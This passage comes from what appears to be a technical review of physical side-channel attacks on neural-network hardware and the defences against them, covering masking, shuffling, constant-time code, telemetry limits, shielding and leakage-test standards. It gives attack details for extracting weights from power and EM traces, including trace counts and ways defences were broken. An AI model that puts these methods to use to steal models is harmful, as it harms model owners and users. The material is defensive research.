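Even modest noise greatly increased the number of traces Qaiss and colleagues needed to copy the eight-layer network. Without noise, they needed 5,000. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bits, they needed about 200,000, and at 8 bits they needed about 400,000. At 16 bits, 800,000 traces were not enough.

The noise in *BarraCUDA* was probably far greater. Qaiss and colleagues could not calculate it directly from the published data, so they simulated the attack and adjusted the noise until the success rate was similar to *BarraCUDA*'s. The best match was a standard deviation of 850 bits. If all 16 bits of a partial sum changed at random, the Hamming distance would have a standard deviation of 2 bits, so the SNR would be about 0.000006.

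With this much noise and 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of 864 first-layer weights and 76.39% of 288 second-layer weights. This version used random weights and inputs, as in *BarraCUDA*. It also gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights, so one mistake could not cause another.

Qaiss and colleagues then tested a trained EfficientNet-B0 on realistic images and made the attacker rely on the weights already recovered. With the same noise and number of traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights (about 293 of 864) and 1.74% of the second layer's (about 5 of 288). The full network has millions of weights. This test differed from the earlier one in several ways, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed to the drop in recovery.

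These percentages count only exact matches, so a weight wrong only in its last bit counts as a failure. The simulated observer also used only one partial sum per weight from each trace, whereas Horvath and colleagues combined several in *Kraken*. A real attacker might therefore do better than the simulated one, but would have to improve greatly on the second-layer results to recover that layer.

### What a partial copy is worth

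An attacker who recovers only the early layers of a model can keep them and train the rest. Qaiss and colleagues tried this with all three of their classifiers. The more layers they had recovered, the less labelled data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The finished copies were also better for designing inputs that fooled the original.

However, the recovered layers came from a noise-free simulation. The baseline was a model trained from scratch, but a real imitator could often start from a free model whose early layers already detect edges and textures. Stolen layers might save less work in that case, which the experiment did not test.

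If the owner has adapted an open model with LoRA, a thief needs only the weights LoRA added, but these usually affect layers throughout the model. An attack that works only on the first layer or two would miss most of them.

### Are integer models easier targets?

Qaiss and colleagues studied floating-point models and left integer models to future work. Many edge devices use 8-bit integers, and hardware commonly adds their products in a 32-bit register. These sums are exact unless they overflow, so the rounding problem largely disappears within a layer. Mohammadi and colleagues consider low-precision models especially easy to attack because each weight has fewer possible values. The exact copies in *Leaky Nets* came from fixed-point and binary models, which fits that view.

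*Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) extended weight and bias recovery to a full model with low-precision numbers. It simulated the leakage from patterns seen on several boards, so it is weaker evidence than an attack on a running device. It also compared an observer who assumed that every bit affected power equally with one who had measured each bit's contribution.

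Some obstacles remain with integer models. Deep layers still receive less varied data, and the chip usually rounds a layer's results before passing them on. The hardware may also combine several weights in one step, which is why Horvath and colleagues recovered far fewer 8-bit parameters than half-precision ones in *BarraCUDA*.

### Combining leakage with ordinary queries

An attacker can also use leakage to get information that is missing from a model's outputs. Many devices output only the predicted class, without a confidence score. Mathematical methods can recover the weights of some networks from these outputs, but they need many queries and work best on simple designs.

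Coqueret and colleagues used EM emissions to find out whether a unit's total was positive or negative before ReLU. The inputs that make the total zero form a boundary whose position depends on the weights. For a unit with two inputs x and y and a total of 2x − 4y + 1, the boundary is the line where 2x − 4y + 1 = 0. Multiplying every term by 3 gives the same line, so the boundary reveals the ratios between the weights but not their overall size. A copied model can still behave like the original, because the next layer's weights can compensate for a difference in size.

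Coqueret and colleagues used this approach to copy a network with 1.7 million parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on 93.2% of pictures. Their copy of the shortened MobileNet, which had only 5,234 parameters, agreed on 88.4%. For comparison, they trained a new MobileNet on the same queries and the original's answers, without using leakage, and it agreed on only 21.1%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

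The full extractions assumed the attacker always knew the correct sign, but in a real test on a Cortex-M7 microcontroller, a single trace gave the correct sign 85.9% of the time. The larger network probably never ran from that board's built-in memory, since its parameters would take up about 6.9 MB in 32-bit format and the board has 2 MB of flash memory.

An accuracy of 85.9% is far too low for this method, because finding one point on a boundary takes about 40 correct answers in a row, and the chance of that is only 0.2%. An attacker could raise the accuracy of each answer to 99.9% by repeating each measurement 13 times and taking the majority answer, and about 96% of the points would then be correct. The remaining errors could still spoil the calculation, and Coqueret and colleagues did not test a version that tolerates them.

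Recording 13 traces of each query would also take time. The 1.7-million-parameter network needed about 67 million queries, which would require about 870 million traces and take just over three months at 100 traces a second. The shortened MobileNet needed about 400,000 queries, which would require about 5 million traces and take about 14 hours at the same rate.

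## How do the defences work, and what do they cost?

An attacker who wants a model's weights usually has to record thousands or millions of runs that use the same weights and the same order of steps. Masking and hiding both make that repetition less useful. Masking randomises the numbers the chip processes, while hiding makes their effect on the power draw harder to find. Programmers can also remove differences in running time, and operators can keep observers away from the meters and the chip.

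### Masking

Masking splits a value into random shares that reveal it only in combination. Suppose a chip has to multiply the input 77 by the weight 3 in arithmetic modulo 256, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 255. It picks a random first share, say 133. The second share must then be 200, because 133 + 200 = 333 and 333 − 256 = 77. The chip multiplies each share separately:

133 × 3 = 399, which wraps round to 143

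200 × 3 = 600, which wraps round to 88

The two results add up to 231, the same as 77 × 3.

An attacker who knows the input and guesses that the weight is 3 would look for signs of 231 in the traces. The chip does not produce that number unless it recombines the shares, and a fully masked network keeps them apart until the final answer. The shares also change on the next run, perhaps to 12 and 65, so the power draw changes even when the input and weight stay the same. The weight is not split in this example, so fetching it from memory could still leak it.

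Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the input. Recording one share many times does not help the attacker, because its average is the same for every input. The attacker has to combine readings of both shares, which is called a second-order attack. The number of traces needed grows in proportion to the variance of the noise for a first-order attack, which uses one reading at a time, and with the square of that variance for a second-order attack. Two shares therefore protect a noisy chip much better than a quiet one. Designers can add more shares, but each one adds computation.

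Lee and colleagues describe two ways to form shares. Arithmetic masking adds them, as in the example. Boolean masking combines them with exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The shares 133 (10000101) and 200 (11001000) give 77 (01001101) by either method. But after the multiplication by 3, the shares are 143 and 88, and their exclusive-or is 215 instead of the correct 231. Boolean masking therefore needs more complicated circuits for arithmetic, but it suits operations on single bits, such as checking a sign.

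### Comparisons and floating-point numbers

ReLU depends on whether the total is negative, which can't be determined from either share alone. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1, so the shares 133 and 200 mean −123 and −56. Applying ReLU to each share would give 0 for both, and so a total of 0, but the shares encode 77, which ReLU should leave unchanged. The chip has to work out the sign of the total without adding the shares together. Choosing the class with the highest score raises the same problem. Some designs use arithmetic masking for sums and Boolean masking for ReLU, but converting between them requires extra protected circuitry.

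Floating-point numbers do not wrap round, and the chip rounds them. Suppose it tries to hide 0.01 behind a random share of 1,000,000. The other share should be −999,999.99, but a 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold that many digits, so the chip stores −1,000,000. The shares then add up to zero rather than 0.01. A smaller random share would preserve 0.01 but could not hide a large number. Lee and colleagues caution that the overheads of existing defences, mostly measured on small models, may not carry over to larger floating-point designs.

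### From MaskedNet to ARMOR

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *MaskedNet*, built the first neural-network hardware with masking. Their FPGA design classified handwritten digits using binary weights. It split each pixel into two shares, a random number and the difference between the pixel and that number, then added up each set of shares separately. A chain of 19 look-up tables, each using a fresh random bit, computed the sign of each total.

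The network's ordinary arithmetic did not wrap round, so the signs of the shares leaked information about the input. If the random number is between 0 and 255, subtracting it from a pixel with a brightness of 200 gives a negative result about 21% of the time, compared with about 80% for a pixel with a brightness of 50. Dubey and colleagues protected this sign bit with balanced logic, a form of hiding.

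The protected design took 7,248 clock cycles per picture, up from 3,192, mainly because the same adders had to process the two sets of shares one after the other. It also needed 2.7 times as many look-up tables, the FPGA's basic logic elements.

A first-order attack on the weights failed with 100,000 traces when masking was on but succeeded with 200 when the random-number generator was switched off, so the protection depends on a reliable supply of random numbers. The 200-trace figure that Karazuba quotes comes from this test, while the figure of 45,000 comes from an attack on the adders of the unprotected design.

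Some leakage remained. A second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700 traces, and the value of the sign bit became distinguishable after about 40,000. The test board produced little noise, so Dubey and colleagues expected every attack to need more traces in practice.

Later the same year, *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) masked an entire network, including the signs. It broke every addition into operations on single bits and used Boolean masking throughout. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so the gate can briefly combine two shares and expose the secret. To deal with these glitches, the design adds registers that make the signals wait for one another.

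Masking made this design only 3.5% slower, but the unprotected version was already slow. It had one adder and took 2.8 million cycles per picture, nearly 900 times as many as the unprotected *MaskedNet* design needed for a similar network. The masked version took up 5.9 times as much area as the unprotected one, and a parallel design would have to enlarge every adder.

In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues tried different adders and combined Boolean masking with shuffling, which made a simple second-order attack harder. In *ModuloNET* (2022), Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues changed the network instead of the defence, training it to use numbers that wrap round so that its arithmetic shares no longer leaked through their signs. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

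| Design | Measured cost | Largest first-order test passed |
|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | 2.3 times the cycles and 2.7 times the look-up tables | 100,000 traces, apart from the sign bit |
| *BoMaNet* | 3.5% more cycles and 5.9 times the area | 2 million traces |
| *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* | 4.7 to 5.4 times the area multiplied by the delay | Millions of traces |
| *ModuloNET* | 34% to 43% fewer logic and storage elements than *BoMaNet*, at a similar speed | 1 million traces |

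Dubey and colleagues also proved that *ModuloNET*'s masked components were secure against an observer who could read any one wire and the signals feeding into it. But the proof covers only the types of leakage in its model, and *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research broke this kind of implementation using power leakage caused by heat.

Masking also works in software, where one method slowed inference by a factor of about 2 to 5. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved performance by 42% over earlier software masking, mainly by using look-up tables to extract sign bits more efficiently. It also removed faulty masking steps that had reduced accuracy. Like the networks in *MaskedNet*, *BoMaNet* and *ModuloNET*, those in *ARMOR* had binary weights, which avoid most of the difficulty of masked multiplication.

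Masking can increase energy use much more for networks with more precise numbers. Lee and colleagues describe an accelerator that splits each value into three Boolean shares. Masking its multiplication and addition circuits straightforwardly would have raised its energy use 37.9 times. The designers reduced this to 5.5 times, with 64% more area, by allowing only weights that were powers of two. Multiplying by such a weight only shifts the binary digits left or right, which is easy to mask. The restriction had little effect on accuracy for detecting irregular heartbeats or epileptic seizures, but those are fairly small tasks.

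Fully homomorphic encryption goes further than masking because it lets a chip calculate with encrypted inputs and never decrypt them, so a power trace reveals nothing useful about the user's data. However, the calculations add errors to the encrypted numbers, and the chip must regularly reduce these errors. Lee and colleagues report that reducing them once can take from several seconds to several minutes, and that this work can take up to 95% of a neural network's running time.

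### Noise, and why averaging weakens it

Hiding makes the power signal harder to find without changing the values being computed. The simplest method is to add noise, for example with a circuit that switches at random. But averaging reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of traces, so if a designer triples the noise, an attacker only has to record nine times as many traces to compensate. Adding the noise also uses extra power on every inference.

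Kurian and colleagues' defence for Google's Edge TPU also depends on added variation. It randomly switches between versions of a layer's weights, which makes the EM signal more variable but does not change the difference between averages that their leakage test detects. With two versions, the test would therefore need about 9.5 times as many traces for the second layer's peak score to return to its unprotected level. But an attacker trying to copy the weights would also have to deal with several versions of them.

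This protection slows inference and training considerably, even when only a few layers have it. Kurian and colleagues trained three versions of the first two layers of an EfficientNet image classifier. Peak scores fell by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second, while accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%. Inference took 62.0 milliseconds instead of 19.5, and training took 2.7 times as long. For a small digit-reading network with eight versions of each layer, inference took about 5 times as long and training 30 times as long.

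### Shuffling and skipping operations

Shuffling changes the order of a layer's calculations from one inference to the next. If a neuron multiplies 100 inputs by their weights in random order, any one multiplication happens at a given moment in only 1% of the traces. Its correlation with the power at that moment therefore falls to about a hundredth of what it was. The number of traces CPA needs is proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker could need up to 10,000 times as many. The partial sum also becomes harder to predict, because the attacker doesn't know which products the chip has already added.

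Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate that attacking a shuffled network with only 35 neurons would take about 47 million measurements. That estimate assumes the order stays secret. The usual shuffling program uses division to turn random numbers into positions in a list. Other researchers found that the power drawn during the division revealed those positions, which let them undo the shuffling.

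Puškáč and colleagues wrote a version that masks the positions and avoids the vulnerable division. It took 4% longer than the earlier shuffling method for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for a layer of 1,000. These figures exclude the time that shuffling itself adds. The new version also needed extra memory for two lists, each as long as the network's largest layer. In tests on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, it prevented CPA from recovering a small network's weights.

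Hardware can also shuffle which multiplier does each calculation, which makes it harder to follow one multiplier with an EM probe. Lee and colleagues describe a design that does this and also draws extra power when the chip is less busy, to keep total power use steady. They estimate that several accelerator defences, including this one, need about twice the area and power or more for the same speed.

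MACPruning, a defence published in 2025, randomly skips some calculations in a network's first layer that matter little to the result, so accuracy should not suffer much. Its designers expected the number of power traces needed for an attack to grow exponentially. However, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) found in *Double Strike* that the traces revealed which calculations the program had treated as important. They targeted the first eight weights of each neuron in the first layer of a small network and recovered 96% of the important weights.

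The original program was not public, so Casalino and colleagues tested their own version on a Cortex-M4. Part of the problem was that it branched differently for important and unimportant pixels. They argue that removing the branches would not be enough, because MACPruning always processes important pixels and only sometimes processes the others.

In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador knew of no attack on a neural network protected against side channels, although Dubey and colleagues had already tested the weak points of their own design. By January 2026, researchers had broken shuffling, random skipping and one kind of masking.

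### Balanced circuits and voltage regulators

Balanced logic uses two wires for each bit, one for the bit and one for its opposite. Before each calculation, the circuit resets both wires to 0. Exactly one then rises to 1, so the number of switches is the same whatever the data. The circuit needs at least twice as many wires, and it uses energy on every cycle even if the data do not change.

In practice the paired wires are never identical. If one is slightly longer than the other, it needs more energy to switch, and the power draw again depends on the data. This is why the sign bit in *MaskedNet* became distinguishable after 40,000 traces. *BoMaNet* notes that even well-balanced circuits have leaked to an EM probe placed over a small area, because the probe can be closer to one wire than to the other. *MaskedNet* used balanced logic only for its sign bits and did not report the overhead of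 balanced logic separately from that of masking.

An on-chip voltage regulator can obscure the circuit's current draw without changing the arithmetic. It takes current from the supply pins, stores a little energy and passes it on to the circuit, so a probe on the pins measures the regulator's current rather than the current used at each step of the calculation. Designers can also randomise the regulator's timing, but averaging over many measurements weakens that protection, as it does any other noise.

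A regulator stores too little energy to supply a whole layer. If a convolutional layer draws more power than the next layer for several milliseconds, the extra energy has to come through the pins, so the layers may remain visible even when single multiplications are hidden. The regulator also does not prevent someone from placing an EM probe over the arithmetic circuits it feeds.

### Constant-time code

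Constant-time code removes data-dependent branches, such as the one in an ordinary ReLU, by running the same instructions for every input. A constant-time ReLU can turn the sign bit of its input into a mask of all zeros or all ones, then apply a bitwise AND to the mask and the input, so that negative inputs become zero and positive inputs stay the same.

The effect on speed depends on the activation function. In one protected set of three functions for a microcontroller, each took 88 clock cycles for every tested input, and in a set of five, each took 108. ReLU takes several times as long as usual because it has to match the slower functions, but the protected sigmoid and tanh use approximations and can be faster than the ordinary versions.

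Another approach makes the timing of activation functions harder to analyse without making it constant. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* reports that this added 2.8% to 11% overhead for a fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons in VGG-19. Puškáč and colleagues class it as a form of hiding.

A constant-time implementation can still leak data through its power use. Suppose a constant-time ReLU writes its result to an 8-bit register that holds zero. A total of 127 flips seven bits, while a total of −5 becomes zero and flips none. Both take the same number of cycles, but the first uses more energy. In *MaskedNet*, the hardware had no branches and always took the same time, yet 200 traces were enough for an attack when masking was off. Joud and colleagues also recovered weights from a microcontroller that used a constant-time ReLU. Constant-time code is still worth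 having because it removes the timing leak, which an attacker can often read from far fewer traces.

### Restricting telemetry

Operators can require administrator rights to read power telemetry, as Linux has done for RAPL since the PLATYPUS attack. They can also make the readings less frequent or less precise, or turn them off.

Taking power readings less often hides short events better than long ones. It may conceal single layers, but an observer can still identify a model's family, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did. Rounding readings or adding random errors can help, but an attacker who can make the model repeat the same work can average out much of the error. Intel's microcode update hides differences between data values but not between kinds of work.

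These restrictions need no changes to the model and need not slow it down, but operators lose information they use to manage cooling, find faults and measure energy use. Tools such as *TokenPowerBench* cannot calculate a language model's energy use without power readings. Operators also have to restrict other signs of power use, since Gao and colleagues identified layers almost as accurately from a processor's clock speed as from RAPL.

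### Separating circuits and customers

A chip designer can give each tenant a separate power domain, with its own supply wires and voltage regulator. A burst of activity in one domain then has much less effect on the voltage in the others. The domains may still share a supply on the circuit board, so a weaker signal can pass between them.

Separate power domains take up space and need more regulators and often more pins. Their boundaries are also fixed at manufacture, but customers need regions of different sizes. Separate domains could also help an attacker with a probe, because the supply to one domain carries less noise from the rest of the chip. The simulated attacks on in-memory chips that measured each tile separately relied on this kind of access.

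Cloud providers can keep other customers' sensors off a chip by giving each customer a whole one, as Amazon does with its FPGAs. This doesn't protect against the provider's own probes or a sensor hidden in a bought component. If a customer's circuit fills 30% of the chip, the other 70% goes unused but still has to be paid for.

### Shielding and tamper protection

A metal enclosure weakens the EM fields that escape from a device. This directly counters long-range measurements such as those of Xiao and colleagues, who identified layers through walls from up to 6 m away. But some of the signal can escape through the openings that the enclosure needs for cables and cooling air. The enclosure also doesn't change the current in the power cable, so the designer has to add a filter there. A filter removes fast variations more easily than the slow ones that distinguish layers.

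Shielding is less useful against someone who owns the device and can open it. Tamper protection uses sensors or a fine mesh of wires to detect when someone opens or drills into the case. The device can then erase the model or the key that decrypts it. The sensors need a battery to keep working while the device is unplugged, and a false alarm can disable a working product. The protection also has to cover every place where a probe could pick up a useful signal, including the outside of the case and the power cable.

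Studies of masking and hiding for neural networks report overheads in time, energy and circuit area, but not the costs of enclosures, batteries or repairs, which vary with the product. Mohammadi and colleagues note that many edge devices have minimal tamper resistance and must be cheap to make. Cameras, drones and sensors are among the easiest devices for an attacker to buy and take apart, but their makers often have the least money to spend on protecting them.

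## Why does no single defence cover every platform?

A defence has to weaken the signal the observer measures, and someone who controls the relevant part of the system has to install it. The chip maker decides which circuits and energy meters a chip has. The operator controls the building, the machine's settings and who shares the hardware. Library authors write the code that turns a trained model into instructions, and the model owner chooses the architecture, weights and number format. The maker of a simple camera may own the model, write the code and design the case, whereas a company that rents a cloud GPU controls little more than the model.

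In the table, "Maker" means that only the chip maker can add the defence, and must do so before manufacture. A TEE is part of a CPU or GPU, so the TEE column covers the defences available for work running inside the TEE.

| Defence | Observer it hinders | Who installs it | CPU or microcontroller | GPU | FPGA | ASIC | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking or shuffling | Probe, on-chip sensor or meter | Library author or circuit designer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Maker | In CPU code |
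| Constant-time code or circuits | Anyone who can time the work | Library author or circuit designer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Maker | In CPU code |
| Random choice between versions of a layer | Probe | Model owner | Possible | Possible | Possible | Tested on the Edge TPU | Possible |
| Balanced circuits | Probe or on-chip sensor | Circuit designer | Maker | Maker | Partly | Maker | Maker |
| Noise circuits | Probe or on-chip sensor | Circuit designer | Maker | Maker | Yes | Maker | Maker |
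| On-chip voltage regulator | Probe on the supply | Chip maker | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker |
| Restricted telemetry | Software on the machine | Operator or chip maker | If it has a meter | Yes | Partly, as tenants can build sensors | If it has a meter | Some products |
| Exclusive use of the hardware | Other customers | Cloud operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarded room, shielding or tamper protection | Outsider with a probe | Operator or device maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

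Even a chip maker, which can add any circuit, must choose which observer to defend against. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a study by Mozipo and Acken of three general-purpose defences. On-chip voltage regulators scrambled the current that a nearby probe measured but were less effective against remote observers, such as another tenant on the same FPGA. A tenant's sensor may draw its power from the same side of the regulator as the circuit it observes, so the regulator does not come between them. Extra capacitors in the chip's package made remote attacks only slightly harder.

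Adding noise to the supply voltage hindered both kinds of observer and multiplied the measurements an attack needed by up to 37. If the same factor applied to a neural network, an attack that needed 100,000 traces would now need 3.7 million. *BarraCUDA* needed up to 20 million traces for some weights, so a patient attacker could still succeed.

Some defences are easy to install, but only for the operator. For cloud GPUs, Sanjaya and colleagues cite a proposal to limit how often customers can read the power draw through nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool. They also describe turning off a processor's automatic speed changes and running it at a fixed base speed, so that its clock speed doesn't reveal its power use. This makes the processor much slower, and may not prevent the leak if the operator has set an unusual power limit.

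### One classifier on four platforms

Suppose a company trains a small classifier that labels photographs of moles as benign or suspicious. The photographs are private, and the company wants to keep the classifier's 8-bit weights secret. The company offers it on four platforms.

The cheapest product is a handheld scanner with a microcontroller. The most plausible observer is a competitor who buys one and measures it with a probe. An insider could also take measurements, as in Horváth and colleagues' example of a hospital employee who attaches an EM probe to a portable ultrasound machine. The company writes all the scanner's code, so it can mask the arithmetic, shuffle each layer and use constant-time activation functions. It could also add a monitor that detects probes by their effect on the battery's electrical behaviour. Sanjaya and colleagues cite one that takes about 22 milliseconds,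 which is fast enough to stop a CPA attack. However, an EM probe that never touches the circuit might not trigger it.

An observer could probably still see where each layer of the scanner's network starts and ends. Masking also protects a quiet chip like this one less well than a noisy one.

A larger camera for clinics uses an edge GPU. The likely observer is again someone with a probe, but the company can no longer use most of its software defences, because NVIDIA's closed TensorRT software chooses the GPU routines. In principle, the company could split each photograph into random shares and run a layer separately on each share. It would have to write its own version of ReLU that works on shares, and it could not check whether the GPU handles the shares safely; for example, one share might overwrite the other in a register. A Tensor Core also adds many products together before it releases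 a result, and the company cannot add fresh random numbers partway through.

The company can still put the camera in a tamper-resistant case and restrict its power telemetry. Restricting telemetry stops other software from reading the GPU's power, but a probe directly measures the current or the field it produces. The architecture is therefore still exposed, and some information about the photographs may be too. An attacker who records at least hundreds of thousands of traces might also recover weights from the first layer.

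In the third version, a cloud provider lets customers share an FPGA, though no provider did so as of October 2026. The most plausible observer is a neighbouring tenant with a voltage sensor. The company designs its own circuit, so it can mask the calculations or surround the classifier with an "active fence". Sanjaya and colleagues describe a fence built to protect encryption. A sensor monitors the chip's voltage and switches on a ring of noise-making circuits to even out the power use that neighbours can detect.

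Another defence, AIAShield, is designed to protect neural networks on FPGAs. Its designers train their own version of the attack and calculate which noise would mislead it most, and AIAShield injects that noise while the network runs. The noise may be less effective against an attacker who uses a different method. With either defence, differences between whole layers could also remain visible, and the provider could still attach its own probe.

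Separating tenants would not help if the company also sold the FPGA board to clinics and someone stole one. The thief would have the whole chip, with no other tenants adding noise, and could place an EM probe directly over it. Without knowing the network's architecture or weights, Horváth and colleagues used traces from an FPGA board to identify which handwritten digit the network was reading. After training on other traces, they were correct 88.6% of the time.

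The fourth version runs on a confidential cloud GPU. Confidential mode shuts out other customers and most of the host's software, so the remaining attacker is the operator, or one of its technicians, with a probe on the power cable. The company can use attestation to check that the GPU is genuine and has the expected firmware and settings. The settings matter because the host's software chooses the GPU's mode, and Nertney describes a developer mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters.

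The company cannot change the current that the confidential GPU draws. An operator might learn the sequence of layers from this current, and perhaps something about the photographs, though this is untested. The weights are probably safer than in the other three versions, since no published attack has recovered a weight from a data-centre GPU.

### When a compiler or number format undoes the protection

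Masking in a program's source code does not guarantee that the compiled program is masked. Suppose the scanner's code splits the number 77 into the Boolean shares 133 and 200, neither of which reveals it. The source code usually doesn't specify which register holds each share, so the compiler decides. If it reuses a register and 200 overwrites 133, the bits that flip are those in which the shares differ:

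10000101 ⊕ 11001000 = 01001101

That result is 77, so the number of flipped bits is the Hamming weight of the secret, just as if the program had written 77 into an empty register. The program still gives the right answers, and a programmer reading the source code would find nothing wrong.

A compiler can also remove the protection when it simplifies the code. If the code calculates 133 × 3 + 200 × 3, the compiler may replace this with (133 + 200) × 3, which saves a multiplication but recombines the shares. A compiler update or a different optimisation setting could introduce either problem. It is unclear how often this happens to masked neural networks.

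Optimisation does not reliably hide a model. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that inferred the layers of neural networks from how optimised programs used a processor's cache. The optimisations had themselves created regular patterns.

A new number format can break masking. In 8-bit arithmetic, the shares 133 and 200 add up to 77 because their total, 333, wraps round. In a 16-bit register the total stays at 333, so the network would use the wrong number. The developer could choose new shares that wrap round at 65,536, but would also have to adapt every step that converts between formats. Smaller shares that never wrap round would give correct totals but could leak through their signs, as *MaskedNet*'s did. Floating-point numbers do not wrap round.

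### How laboratories test for leakage

Testing a device against every known attack takes a lot of work, and the list keeps growing. In 2011, researchers at Cryptography Research proposed a broader approach, Test Vector Leakage Assessment, which checks for any sign that power depends on the data. Its fixed-versus-random test compares power traces from one repeated input with traces from random inputs, looking for a difference between their averages at each point in the trace. Kurian and colleagues used this kind of test on Google's Edge TPU.

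The best-known public standard is ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules*, whose current edition dates from 2024. It applies to products that encrypt data or store keys and are designed to meet one of the top two of four security levels. Testers treat the product as a closed box and look for leaks through timing, power and EM emissions.

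The statistics are easy to get wrong. In 2019, Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, examined the previous edition, from 2016. It allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each point in a trace and required a second batch of traces to show a difference in the same direction. The chance that a point without a leak fails both times is 0.05 × 0.025, or 0.125%. That seems low, but a trace can have thousands of points, and one failure is enough to fail the device. If the points are independent, the chance that a leak-free device fails is

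1 − (1 − 0.00125)ⁿ

where n is the number of points. With 1,000 points, the chance is 71%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Whitnall and Oswald concluded that laboratories following the 2016 edition to the letter would fail nearly every device. They recommended making the threshold stricter as the number of points increases. ISO/IEC has since updated the test methods, so this criticism may not apply to the 2024 edition.

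A test can also miss real leaks. The number of traces it needs is

N = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical variation within a group. The values of z₁ and z₂ depend on how many false alarms and missed leaks the tester will accept. A leak 10 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many traces to find.

Whitnall and Oswald estimated how many traces a test would need to reliably find a single leak among 100,000 points in a protected program. It would need about 110,000 if the effect size, d, were 0.04, which they had observed in real devices, and about 180 million if d were 0.001. The 2016 edition required 10,000 traces for one security level and 100,000 for the other. Earlier studies had shown that attackers could exploit leaks too small for tests of that size to find.

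### What a pass shows

A device passes a leakage test when the tester finds no leak of the kinds the test covers, with the number of traces and the equipment used. An attack may still succeed with no more traces than the test used. Whitnall and Oswald point out that an attacker who targets a known weakness can succeed with fewer traces than a general test needs to find it.

ISO/IEC acknowledges the limits of its standard. The required tests cover only first-order attacks, so they would not detect an attack that combines readings of two shares. They can provide low to medium but not high assurance, because the tester cannot see inside the product. They also check for leaks only while the product is using a key, not, for example, while the key moves between parts of the chip. For a neural network, the equivalent would be testing the multiplications but not the loading of weights from memory.

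Even if it worked perfectly, a fixed-versus-random test would miss much of what can leak from a neural network. The fixed-input and random-input traces come from the same network, so the boundaries between layers appear in both averages and cancel out. A device could therefore pass even if every trace clearly showed the network's architecture. The test also varies only the inputs, so a detected leak does not show whether an attacker could recover the weights.

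A pass applies only to the implementation that the laboratory tested. If the mole-checking company changed its scanner's compiler, number format or microcontroller after the test, it would have to test again. The scanner's result would also be no evidence about the GPU version, even if both used the same weights.

### Does any scheme certify neural-network accelerators?

The main public tests for power leakage are all for cryptographic products. A US government programme validates cryptographic modules under the FIPS 140-3 standard. *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out the programme's requirements for side-channel tests, which replace an annex to the international standard. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists changes to the programme's guidance up to November 20, 2026. These changes deal with matters such as encryption, keys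 and random numbers, and none covers neural networks. A companion standard on test equipment (ISO/IEC, 2020) is also for cryptographic modules.

It is unclear whether any other scheme certifies neural-network accelerators against power leakage. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, covers more than encryption. Its laboratories test high-security products against the most effective known attacks, but Whitnall and Oswald note that the list of attacks is not public. A certificate for a chip that contains an accelerator could cover only the chip's encryption circuits, so buyers would need to check what the laboratory tested.

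Companies can still choose to run the same statistical tests on neural networks. But they would have to decide for themselves which secrets to test for and how many traces are enough, so one company's pass might mean much less than another's.

### The case for guarding the hardware

The simplest defences, keeping strangers away from the hardware and not sharing it, work on every platform. They do not depend on the compiler or number format, and they work with closed GPU libraries and finished ASICs. According to Horváth and colleagues, the physical attacks in their review generally assume that the attacker can get close to the device and has an identical one to practise on, and that the target has no countermeasures. A locked building keeps most outsiders from getting close to the device.

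Exclusive use of a machine protects against neighbours who use on-chip sensors or power telemetry. This matters because Sanjaya and colleagues consider software-based and remote attacks the most common kinds, mainly because the meters and sensors are easy to reach. A company that runs its own models in its own data centre also does not have to trust an outside operator, so guards and exclusive hardware may be a better use of its money than masking, which would slow down every inference.

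These measures are weaker when someone else operates the hardware. Nertney lists restricted entry, vetted technicians and separate management networks as the basics of data-centre security, but customers cannot check remotely that these are in place, even with attestation. Devices that customers take home have no guards, and Sanjaya and colleagues expect physical attacks to become more common as more of these devices run neural networks.

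The mole-checking company could stop selling devices and run the classifier only on its own locked servers. That would keep its weights away from competitors with probes. But the company would then operate the hardware, and the clinics would have to trust it with their patients' photographs.
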